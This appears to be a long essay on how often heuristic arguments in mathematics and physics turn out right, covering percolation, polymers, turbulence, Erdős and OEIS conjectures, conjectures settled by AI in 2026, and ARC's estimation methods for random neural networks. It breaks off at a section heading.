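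Physicists also expected that there is no infinite cluster exactly at the critical value in any dimension from two upwards. Mathematicians had proved this in two dimensions and in high dimensions, but not in three. 华尔街见闻's *Claude拿下概率论「圣杯」，AI跨过菲尔兹奖终点线* reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved the conjecture in 2026 and that the proof checker Lean verified it.

### Self-avoiding walks

A self-avoiding walk moves between neighbouring points of a grid without visiting any point twice. It is a simple model of a polymer, a long chain molecule whose links cannot occupy the same place. An ordinary random walk of N steps typically ends about √N from its start. Physicists predict that a self-avoiding walk in two dimensions ends about N^(3/4) away. For 10,000 steps, these distances are roughly 100 and 1,000.

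Bernard Nienhuis derived the exponent 3/4 in 1982 from a model of closed loops on the honeycomb lattice. Each loop multiplies the weight of a pattern by a number n. Setting n to 0 removes every pattern with a closed loop, so only a single open walk remains. Nienhuis solved the model by relating it to electric charges in the plane, but did not prove that the steps were valid. Physicists later derived 3/4 again using conformal field theory. *Critical Exponents, Hyperscaling and Universal Amplitude Ratios* reports that simulations of walks of up to 80,000 steps agree with this value.

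Nienhuis also predicted how many walks there are. The number of N-step walks on any regular lattice grows roughly like μ^N, and for the honeycomb he found

μ = √(2 + √2) = 1.847759…

*The surprising connection between exactly solved lattice models and discrete holomorphicity* (2012) notes that extensive counts of walks had confirmed this value to high precision before anyone proved it. Hugo Duminil-Copin and Smirnov proved it 28 years after it was predicted, in *The connective constant of the honeycomb lattice equals √(2+√2)* (2010). They assigned a complex number to each edge of the lattice so that the numbers satisfy half of a discrete version of the Cauchy–Riemann equations, which characterise angle-preserving maps. That half is enough to determine μ. The method doesn't work for the square lattice, whose exact μ is unknown.

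The other half would lead to the exponent 3/4. Greg Lawler, Oded Schramm and Werner identified a random curve, SLE(8/3), as the only possible large-scale limit of the walk if that limit exists and is conformally invariant. The exponent would follow from these two conditions, but no one has proved either for flat lattices. *Convergence of the self-avoiding walk on random quadrangulations to SLE8/3* (2017) does describe a proof of convergence for walks on certain random surfaces.

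Results that don't assume conformal invariance were very weak until recently. Gowers cites a proved lower bound of N^(1/4) for the average distance and an upper bound only slightly better than N. *Quantitative sub-ballisticity of self-avoiding walk on ℤ^d* (Arikök, Panagiotis and colleagues, 2026) gave the first explicit improvement on N for square and cubic lattices. Its bound is N divided by a function of log* N, the number of times you have to take logarithms, starting from N, to reach 1 or less. The improvement is tiny, because log* N is at most 5 for every N with fewer than 19,000 digits.

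More is known about the honeycomb. *Quantitative sub-ballisticity of self-avoiding walk on the hexagonal lattice* (2026) gives an upper bound of N/log N. OpenAI then lowered it to N^(3/4+o(1)), where the o(1) term shrinks to zero, among the results it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Walks on the honeycomb therefore spread no faster than Nienhuis predicted, but proving that they spread as fast would require a much better lower bound.

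### Flory's polymer argument

The chemist Paul Flory had found a much simpler way to estimate polymer sizes in the 1940s. Bhattacharjee, Giacometti and Maritan (2013), in *Flory theory for Polymers*, set out the argument for a chain of N links and size R in d dimensions. Stretching the chain reduces the number of shapes it can take, at a cost of about R²/N. Crowding makes links repel each other. There are about N² pairs of links in a volume of R^d, so repulsion costs about N²/R^d. Leaving out constants, the total is

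cost ≈ R²/N + N²/R^d

The cost is lowest when the two terms are about equal, which gives R^(d+2) ≈ N³, or

R ≈ N^(3/(d+2))

The formula gives an exponent of 1 in one dimension, 3/4 in two, 3/5 in three and 1/2 in four. The first value is correct because a chain on a line can only be straight, and 3/4 agrees with Nienhuis's value. In four dimensions physicists also expect 1/2, with a small logarithmic correction. Above four dimensions, the formula would make a repelling chain more compact than an ordinary random walk, which is impossible, so physicists use 1/2 instead. Takashi Hara and Gordon Slade proved that 1/2 is correct in five or more dimensions.

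Both terms are too large. The repulsion term counts collisions as if the links were scattered independently at random through the volume, but real links avoid each other and meet much less often. The stretching term uses the statistics of a chain without repulsion. The first error makes the predicted chain too large and the second makes it too small, so they nearly cancel.

The formula wrongly predicts how much a chain's size varies. In three dimensions, both terms grow like N^(1/5) at the preferred size, so the relative spread in size should shrink like N^(−1/10) as the chain gets longer. In fact, the relative spread stays about the same however long the chain is.

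Attempts to improve the argument show how much it depends on this cancellation. In *Flory theory revisited*, Orland derives Flory's formula as the first step of a systematic expansion, but some later corrections grow without limit as the chain gets longer. *Flory Exponents from a Self-Consistent Renormalization Group* remarks that controlled approximations meant to improve on Flory do considerably worse. *Geometrical Lattice models for N=2 supersymmetric theories in two dimensions* calls Flory's assumptions "crude, and notably wrong", but suggests that the formula is exact in two dimensions because of a hidden supersymmetry of polymers, which Flory's argument doesn't use.

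The cancellation is incomplete in three dimensions. Clisby (2010), in *Accurate estimate of the critical exponent ν for self-avoiding walks*, simulated walks of up to 33 million steps and found an exponent of 0.587597 ± 0.000007. Flory's 0.6 is only 2 per cent higher, but the resulting error in a chain's predicted size grows with its length. If the formula were adjusted to be right for short chains, it would overestimate the size of a million-link chain by about 19 per cent.

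The same reasoning is less accurate for a flexible sheet whose parts cannot pass through each other. It predicts that a sheet of side L crumples in three dimensions to a size of about L^(4/5), but simulated sheets stay roughly flat, with a size proportional to L. Nobody could have foreseen this failure from Flory's success with chains, which depended on a cancellation that need not happen for sheets.

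### Kolmogorov's theory of turbulence

In a turbulent fluid, large eddies break up into smaller ones until friction turns their energy into heat. In 1941 Kolmogorov proposed a theory of the scales in between. He assumed that the difference in velocity between two points depends only on their distance r and on ε, the average rate at which each kilogram of fluid loses energy. The only combination of these with the units of a velocity is (εr)^(1/3). Therefore

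average of (velocity difference)^p ∝ r^(p/3)

The number p is called the order. For p = 3 and velocities measured along the line between the points, Kolmogorov derived an exact law from the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The average is −(4/5)εr, so the exponent is exactly 1.

At other orders, the theory depends on the energy loss being spread evenly. Lev Landau objected early on that it varies from place to place. If all the loss happened in a tenth of the fluid, at ten times the average rate, the average of ε^(p/3) would be unchanged for p = 3, but 10 times larger for p = 6 and 1,000 times larger for p = 12. The loss is more concentrated at smaller distances, so high-order averages of velocity differences shrink more slowly than Kolmogorov predicted as the distance decreases.

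*Scaling exponents saturate in three-dimensional isotropic turbulence* (Iyer, Sreenivasan and Yeung, 2020) tested the theory in simulations with up to 16,384 grid points in each direction. The exact law for order 3 held to within about 1 per cent. For order 2 the exponent was 0.72 rather than the predicted 0.67, and the gap did not close as the turbulence became stronger. For velocities measured across the line between the points, the exponents stopped rising at about 2 as the order increased, whereas the theory predicts 3.33 at order 10.

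Until 2026 nobody had shown that the exponents also level off for velocities measured along the line. Gupta and Bewley (2026), in *Experimental Evidence for Longitudinal Scaling Exponent Saturation in Shear Turbulence*, recorded the flow in a wind tunnel 40,000 times a second for ten days, using a probe small enough to catch the sharpest changes. From order 12 onwards the exponent stayed at 2.2 ± 0.1, whereas Kolmogorov's theory gives 4 at order 12 and 4.67 at order 14. At order 12, Kolmogorov's theory predicts that reducing the distance tenfold lowers the average by a factor of 10,000, but the measured exponent implies a factor of about 160. The upper and lower halves of the flow moved at steadily different speeds, a situation Kolmogorov's theory does not cover, and the exponents did not level off in weaker turbulence. Katepalli Sreenivasan and Victor Yakhot's theory, developed after Kolmogorov's,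 allowed for levelling off but put the limit at about 7.3.

High orders are sensitive to rare events. At order 12, a velocity difference ten times the usual size counts a trillion times as much. Gupta and Bewley found that the probability of a very large difference falls roughly like r^2.2. This is close to the r² that would be expected if the violent motion were concentrated in thin filaments, because the chance that a randomly placed point lies within r of a line is proportional to r². Maier's theorem showed that Cramér's model of the primes also fails in rare cases.

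### Testing the symmetry itself

The successful predictions in geometry and for critical patterns in the plane were mostly exact numbers that a theory produced before anyone could look them up. But how much an exact number counts as evidence depends on where it came from. The guess of 17/48 was exact but false, and Flory's 3/4 was also exact.

Some of the checks were also more independent than others. The numbers of lines and conics came from classical geometry, which did not rely on string theory. For walks in the plane, the agreement between Nienhuis's derivation and conformal field theory is weaker evidence, because both assume that the lattice has a well-behaved large-scale limit. Counting walks by computer does not require that assumption, so the match with √(2 + √2) was better evidence.

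Mirror symmetry and conformal invariance made the calculations possible, but arguments that rely on a symmetry can also fail. The failed derivation for random-field magnets relied on supersymmetry, and Kolmogorov's theory assumes that turbulence looks statistically the same at every scale once velocities are multiplied by the right factor. Such arguments depend on whether the system has the symmetry, which people can often test before they have a proof. In the early 1990s, Robert Langlands and colleagues simulated percolation in regions of different shapes and found that the crossing probabilities agreed with conformal invariance, years before Smirnov's proof.

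Kolmogorov's assumption about turbulence fails the corresponding test. It implies that the distribution of velocity differences has the same shape at every distance, apart from its width, but in measurements very large differences become relatively more common as the distance shrinks. The average of order 3 alone doesn't show this, because the exact law holds whether or not the energy loss is evenly spread.

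## Is the known record a fair sample?

The heuristic arguments people still discuss are mostly those that turned out strikingly right, like the curve counts on the quintic, or strikingly wrong, like Kolmogorov's exponents for turbulence. Nobody keeps a list of the ordinary ones, so the famous cases show how heuristic arguments can fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### What a failure rate would need

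To calculate a failure rate, someone would have to list questions before anyone knew the answers, record the heuristic prediction for each, and wait until all of them were settled. People who draw up the list afterwards tend to pick memorable cases. If nobody recorded the predictions, people can easily misremember what experts expected. The questions that stay open may also differ from those mathematicians settle.

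A formula shows how much open questions can matter. Suppose that a fraction f of conjectures are false, and that mathematicians settle false ones with probability s and true ones with probability t. Among settled conjectures, the share that turn out false is

f × s / (f × s + (1 − f) × t)

If 10 per cent of conjectures are false, and mathematicians settle 60 per cent of the false ones but only 20 per cent of the true ones, then 25 per cent of settled conjectures are false. False conjectures could well be settled more often, because one counterexample refutes a claim about all numbers, whereas a true claim may have no proof. But false conjectures can also be underrepresented among settled ones, since a counterexample with hundreds of digits is very hard to find.

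Publication also biases the record. Researchers rarely publish guesses that a short computation refutes, though a few failures found late, such as the one behind Skewes's number, become better known than most successes.

Christiano and colleagues claim that an unexplained regularity would be famous. This is plausible only for regularities that people have noticed, and the bias in the last digits of consecutive primes went largely unnoticed for years. The claim also doesn't cover heuristic arguments whose false predictions somebody later explained. Those failures are no longer strange, so they have no particular reason to become famous.

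Polls of experts would at least put predictions on record. William Gasarch polled computer scientists on whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. In 2002, 61 of 100 said that it does not and 9 said that it does. By 2019, about 88 per cent said that it does not. Nobody seems to have run a similar poll on the large problems that AI settled in 2026.

### The Erdős problems

The largest public tally of verdicts covers the problems of Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, catalogues online. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems counts 1,221 entries as of 17 October 2026. By then mathematicians, and lately AI models, had proved 336 of the statements, disproved 139 and solved 101 in some other way. The other 645 were open or unresolved. Of the 475 statements proved or disproved, 29 per cent were false.

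The open problems make this figure very uncertain. If false statements are three times as likely as true ones to be settled, about 12 per cent of all the statements are false. If they are a third as likely, about 55 per cent are false.

The catalogue was not fixed in advance either. Willems reports that it grew by 229 problems in just over a year, and 54 entries were already solved when Bloom added them. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old and had gone unnoticed. A disproof also doesn't necessarily mean that a heuristic argument failed. Erdős often asked whether something was true without saying what he expected, and a count of proofs and disproofs doesn't show whether anyone had a reason to expect a yes.

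*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) comes closer to a proper test. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 open conjectures, and he and Adamczewski ran AI models on all of them. Over repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra proved three and disproved two. Two false statements out of five is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 5 to 85 per cent. By 29 October people and AI models had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Even this list is not a set of predictions, because three of its entries give different values (5, 6 and 7) for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart match, and at least two of them must be false.

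Both disproofs went against what Erdős expected. One concerns a 1931 problem that he called "perhaps my first serious problem", about sets of n positive whole numbers, none larger than N, in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) have this property, and Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction brought N down to about 0.22 × 2^n. GPT-6 Astra proved that N can be smaller than any given fraction of 2^n if n is large enough.

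The presumption of independence would not have helped with this problem. There are about 10^96 ways to choose 20 numbers up to 524,288. Each choice contains 1.74 billion pairs of non-overlapping selections, and a typical pair has about a one in 2.8 million chance of having equal sums. If the pairs were independent, the chance that a choice has no equal sums would be about e^(−630), and the expected number of such choices would be below 10^(−170). Yet the powers of two from 1 to 524,288 are one such choice. Finding the best possible arrangement is hard with this kind of reasoning because the best arrangement is usually highly structured.

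The other disproof is about networks in which every part with n points can be made two-colourable by removing at most f(n) links. A colouring must give linked points different colours. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that however slowly f grows, some such network needs infinitely many colours. GPT-6 Astra proved that if f grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice.

### Conjectures with and without a reason

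A better test of heuristic arguments would compare conjectures that had a reason behind them with conjectures that only extended a pattern. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) contains many of both. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to pick conjectures from the OEIS and translate 492 of them into Lean. Their AI agent settled 44. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) then gave general-purpose models a budget of $50 per conjecture, and the best model settled 147.

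Some of these verdicts are about the wrong statement. In the discussion below *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026), one contributor pointed out a "disproof" based on confusing two sequences, and another found a counterexample at zero to a conjecture about positive numbers. Adamczewski recommends being sceptical of any conjecture settled for less than $5.

The verdicts that cost the most to reach should be the safest. Of the 20 conjectures that cost most to settle, the models proved 14 and disproved 6. Peter Bala had proposed ten of the 20, and nine of his were true. In most of his ten, he conjectured that two particular terms of a sequence leave the same remainder when divided by a high power of a prime. Mathematicians had already proved similar facts about binomial coefficients, so there was some reason to expect more of them. His false conjecture involved an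 unusually high power. He predicted that a certain difference is divisible by 7^25, but it is divisible only by 7^24.

Three of the six disproved conjectures were by Zhi-Wei Sun, who proposed 37 per cent of the whole list. Two of these were exact descriptions of the numbers that can be written in only one way in a certain form. One fails at 51,156 and the other at 69,383.

Sun's third conjecture shows what even a rough estimate can add. Divide 2^k − k by n for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until every possible remainder has appeared. Sun conjectured that this always takes fewer than 2(p − 1) steps, where p is the nth prime. If the remainders were random, the problem would be like collecting a complete set of n cards by drawing them at random. That takes about n ln n draws, and the chance of needing more than n(ln n + c) is about e^(−c). Since the nth prime is about n(ln n + ln ln n − 1), the chance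 that Sun's limit fails at n is about

e² / (n (ln n)²)

Summing this over every n above 10,000 gives about 0.8 expected failures. So even after the conjecture had been checked up to 10,000, its chance of being true, according to the heuristic argument, would have been slightly less than even. The conjecture fails at n = 550,172. Chance may not fully explain this failure, because at this n the powers of 2 repeat every 29,400 steps and the remainders are less random than the estimate assumes.

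### Problems that AI settled

The large problems that AI settled in 2026 are a fresh sample, because experts had formed opinions about them before anyone knew the answers. The middle column of the table summarises those opinions. It is approximate because it is based on what mathematicians had written or were known to think, not on surveys.

| Statement | Earlier opinion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
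| VP ≠ VNP | Strongly expected | True |
| L = BPL | Widely expected | True |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Divided | True |
| Cycle double cover conjecture | Conjectured, strength of belief unclear | True |
| Smooth Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth | Divided | False |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Widely believed | False |
| Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions | No clear consensus | False |
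| Connes's rigidity conjecture | Conjectured, strength of belief unclear | False |
| Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture | Conjectured, strength of belief unclear | False |

In 1979, Leslie Valiant proposed VP ≠ VNP, the claim that no method can compute the permanent of a square table of numbers with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a power of the table's size. The permanent is defined like the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. An efficient method would have made it easy to count the solutions to a huge range of hard problems. By Gowers's principle, we should not expect such an apparent miracle. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026.

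L = BPL is the claim that random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory. Researchers expected this because they already knew how to replace the random choices with calculated ones, provided certain other problems are as hard as they seem. OpenAI proved L = BPL in October.

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. Specialists disagreed about it. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an unexpectedly fast algorithm for such puzzles, which many took as evidence against the conjecture, and in 2018 a proof of a weaker version moved opinion back towards it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*,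 reports that OpenAI's October release included a proof with a Lean certificate, and that hardly anyone understood it at first. Since experts had no agreed prediction, the result is not evidence for or against their judgement.

There was a heuristic argument of sorts that flows obeying the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up, meaning that their speeds could become infinite in a finite time. A flow that obeys the equations still obeys them at half the size and twice the speed, if time runs four times as fast. In three dimensions, the smaller flow has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so its total energy is half the original. A limit on total energy therefore can't stop a flow from concentrating into ever smaller and faster regions. In two dimensions the total energy stays the same, and mathematicians proved long ago that smooth flows remain smooth. The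 argument explains why blowup was possible in three dimensions but doesn't show that it happens. In 2014 Terence Tao proved blowup for a modified version of the equations with the same energy law, and suggested that a similar approach might work for the real ones.

OpenAI proved in September 2026 that flows can blow up under a smooth outside force. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls this the second solution of a Millennium Prize problem. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), mathematicians expected the version with a force to be much easier. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved blowup without a force in November.

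The clearest defeat for expert opinion was the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). He conjectured that the maximum grows hardly faster than n, as the number of pairs does for a well-chosen square grid. This was "widely believed" for decades, according to a passage quoted below tedsanders's post *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. An OpenAI model then used number theory to construct arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Like the problem about distinct sums, this one asks for the best possible arrangement, and much of the evidence for the conjecture was that nobody had found an arrangement better than the grid.

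The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map that stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere has a polynomial inverse. Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample of degree 7 in three dimensions. Liu says experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. Alain Connes conjectured that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson lists the disproof of this conjecture among OpenAI's August results. The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture is about sending goods through a network without splitting any customer's order. In *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών*, Nikitas (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Pro refuted it after four short prompts.

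None of these refuted conjectures seems to have been based on a numerical estimate like the one for twin primes. The Riemann hypothesis and the Cohen–Lenstra average for p = 5, which both fit detailed predictions of random models, turned out to be true. This is some evidence that quantitative heuristics are more reliable than bare conjectures, but the sample is small and AI companies chose most of it.

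Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao as saying of AI results that "successes are announced and failures are not". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls its August results a selection. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that, according to OpenAI's Noam Brown, the company had also tried other major problems without success. For the October release, the approximate number of problems tried is known. Liu reports 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, so the model produced no result for about 91 per cent of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21 per cent. The share of refuted statements could be higher, since some of the other results may refute a statement by a general argument.

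Problems that AI can solve may also be unusual. According to the cycle double cover conjecture, any network that stays connected when any one link is cut has a collection of loops that uses each link exactly twice. The conjecture had been open for about fifty years when GPT-5.6 Sol proved it. In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Howlett (2026) quotes the mathematician Noga Alon, who was surprised that the proof is short. If AI settles the problems with short solutions first, the early results may be a poor guide to the rest.

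### Errors in published proofs

Published proofs contain errors too, and nobody seems to have checked a random sample to measure how often. Lists of known errors have the same weakness as lists of failed heuristics. Maurice Lecat filled more than 100 pages of a 1935 book with mathematicians' mistakes, but he had no count of correct proofs to compare them with.

David Hilbert at least fixed his list of 23 problems in advance, in 1900. Errors in published work on two of them went unnoticed for decades. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a positive answer to the 21st problem, about constructing differential equations with prescribed behaviour around certain points. Mathematicians accepted it until the 1980s, and in 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh showed that it was false with a counterexample. In 1923 Henri Dulac published a proof of a finiteness theorem connected with the 16th problem. Yulij Ilyashenko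 found a gap in the proof in 1981, and he and Jean Écalle later proved the theorem separately.

Even a published refutation may not convince the author. In 1998 Carlos Simpson gave a counterexample to a theorem that Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published in 1991. By his own account, Voevodsky did not accept that the proof was wrong until 2013.

Computer checks of famous theorems have mostly confirmed them. Georges Gonthier's team completed a formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem on finite groups in 2012, and Thomas Hales's team did the same in 2014 for the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. Hales's team had to correct errors in the original argument but still proved the theorem. In 2024 people formalising Fermat's Last Theorem found a faulty proof of a 1960s lemma on which a large theory depends, and experts soon repaired the proof. People choose to formalise important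 results that many others have read closely, so the proofs in ordinary papers may well be less reliable.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing proofs written by AI, about half of which it had not verified. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen, about 2 per cent in all. The share with errors is at least that high, because few people had had time to read the manuscripts. Liu also describes a checking program, OSVerify, that found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, though some may be minor. Three AI models reviewed a number theory paper over twelve rounds and missed an error that OSVerify then found.

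Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. Pelc observed that, in general, passing such a check doesn't show that the written proof is correct, nor does failing one show that the theorem is false. The formal statement can also differ from the question people meant to ask. For example, Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent first solved versions of two Erdős problems about the density of sets of numbers that used the wrong definition of density, and had to solve them again after experts corrected the statements.

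## Do heuristic estimates work on neural networks?

One weakness of the mathematical record is that it consists mostly of famous cases. With neural networks, researchers can generate as many examples as they like, make a heuristic estimate for each, and check it by running the network. Most such tests so far come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose 2022 paper named the presumption of independence. ARC's methods work very well on some networks with random weights, but among trained networks they have worked only on tiny ones.

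### Heuristic estimators

ARC has proposed a heuristic estimator as a counterpart to a proof checker, and uses a simple sum to show how it should revise its estimate as it receives arguments. The sum is of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A calculation showing that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises it to 90.5. Another showing that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is exact.

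ARC wants an estimator's estimate of a sum to equal the sum of its estimates. If an argument proves that a quantity lies between two numbers, the estimate should lie between them. The estimator's errors should also be unpredictable from the arguments it has already been given, because if the next argument could be expected to raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher. ARC tried to make this property precise by requiring the errors to average zero over a class of quantities. This caused problems even with a small set of simple arguments, for example about the permanent of a matrix, and ARC gave up that version. ARC has no general estimator, so its experiments test methods designed for particular kinds of problem.

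### A circuit with three inputs

A small circuit shows what such a method has to do. Let x, y and z each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and define

f = x AND (y OR z)

g = y AND (x OR z)

The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of f and g is 1. Each of them is 1 with probability 3/8, and

P(output is 1) = P(f) + P(g) − 2 × P(f and g)

If f and g were independent, P(f and g) would be 9/64 and the probability that the output is 1 would be 30/64. But the output is 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, so the true probability is 16/64. The estimate is wrong because f and g share inputs. Both are 1 whenever x and y are, so P(f and g) is 16/64. The missing 7/64 is the covariance of f and g, a measure of how far they vary together, and including it gives the right answer.

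A large circuit has too many inputs to list, so a practical method has to work out the covariance of f and g from earlier parts of the circuit. Here those parts are x, y, (y OR z) and (x OR z). Using only their averages gives 30/64 for the output. Including the covariance of each pair gives 14/64, adding the relations among three parts gives 18/64, and adding the relation among all four gives exactly 16/64. These relations are described by numbers called cumulants, of which the first-order ones are averages and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Each higher order measures what the lower orders leave out.

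### Cumulant propagation

ARC's 2022 paper proposed applying the same bookkeeping to larger computations and called this cumulant propagation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) developed it for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and variance 1, so all their cumulants are known. The method then works through the network one layer at a time, in two steps.

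The first step multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the results. The cumulants of these sums can be calculated exactly from the cumulants of the inputs. For example, the variance of aX + bY is a² times the variance of X, plus b² times the variance of Y, plus 2ab times their covariance.

The second step applies the layer's fixed rule, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a unit's input is normally distributed with average 0 and variance 1, its output averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In general, the method writes ReLU as a series suited to normal distributions and keeps the leading terms. It also drops nearly all cumulants above a chosen order K, which amounts to assuming a form of independence. When K is 2, the assumption is that three units have no relation beyond what their covariances imply. After the last layer, the method returns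 the estimated average output without running the network on any inputs.

Dropping the higher orders is reasonable in a wide network with random weights, because two different units in the same layer are nearly unrelated. Their covariance is typically of order 1/√n, where n is the number of units per layer, or about 1/16 for 256 units. But terms in which the same unit appears more than once don't shrink as the network gets wider, because a unit is always related to itself. Wu and colleagues correct for these terms separately. When they left out this correction and a smaller one, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

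### The matching sampling principle

For several years ARC had no standard for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. In 2025 it adopted one, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Sampling N random inputs takes the time of N runs and gives an average squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator that meets three requirements for any N, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure:

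- It takes no longer than N runs, up to a constant factor.
- Its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the structure of the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. A researcher at ARC illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. If 60 out of 100 randomly chosen numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 60 per cent. A mechanistic estimator starts from 50 per cent and corrects only for the hundred numbers it has checked, so its estimate rises by about a millionth of a percentage point. A larger change would require an argument that numbers with an even number of prime factors are more common.

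To keep explanations from simply stating the answer, ARC limits each explanation to roughly the size of the network and requires the estimator to use it to answer many randomly chosen questions.

The case for the conjecture rests on the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 for 49 per cent of its inputs, although a simple heuristic argument predicts 50. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, something explains it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit share inputs, as f and g do, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first ten input bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations, which are few enough for the estimator to check them all.

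Structure can be much more useful for rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^(−18). Direct sampling would need about 10^18 runs to detect it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability from about a million runs and multiply the results. The answer would be far too low if the conditions had a common cause.

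### Results on wide random networks

Wu and colleagues proved that their best method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling as the width n grows. The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU.

They also tested ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, averaging over five random sets of weights. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion inputs. Their methods beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the methods often take longer than sampling in practice, because ARC did not seriously try to optimise the code for real hardware.

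To test rare events, they changed the final rule to output 1 if a unit's value was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the third-order method had a typical error below 30 per cent for probabilities near one in 570,000. At that probability, 5,695 samples would give an estimate of zero about 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise one at least a hundred times too high. The third-order method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 100 times lower.

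This is a better result on rare events than Cramér's model of the primes achieved, but the test was easier because the weights were independent random numbers. They had no structure like the divisibility by small primes that Cramér's model ignored. The 30 per cent is an average over many random networks and doesn't bound the error for any one of them.

ARC has had similar success with other random problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers three, including counting the solutions of a random 3-SAT formula. Each answer is an average of a product of many random factors. The method multiplies in one factor at a time, simplifying the result after each step by keeping the parts most likely to affect the final answer. It roughly matches or beats sampling on 3-SAT and the overlap of random half-spaces, but does worse than sampling on the permanents of random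 tables of 0s and 1s.

### Deeper networks and a public contest

Cumulant propagation becomes less accurate as networks get deeper, because errors from each layer carry into the next. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers.

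In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to do better in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants estimated the average outputs of random ReLU networks within a fixed computing budget, using any method. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

The first prize round used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that one contestant found that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The census covers only published methods, and the contestants at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing.

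For the second round, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This cut L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as in the four-layer networks that Wu and colleagues tested. If their conjecture describes the actual error, the third-order method's squared error should fall by a factor of about 500. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, a contestant who was about tenth on the public leaderboard in September, reports that cumulant methods beat sampling about 200-fold on these networks. This is good evidence that the methods work at this shape, but it doesn't offset the first-round result, because the organisers chose the new shape after seeing sampling do well on the old one.

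504aldo also relied on a pattern that nobody has explained. Part of the fourth-order cumulants was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant for each layer. Using these constants, which were fitted on eight public networks, roughly halved the squared error. Like a regularity in a table of primes, the pattern holds where people have checked it, but there is no known reason to expect it in other networks.

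### Why training is harder

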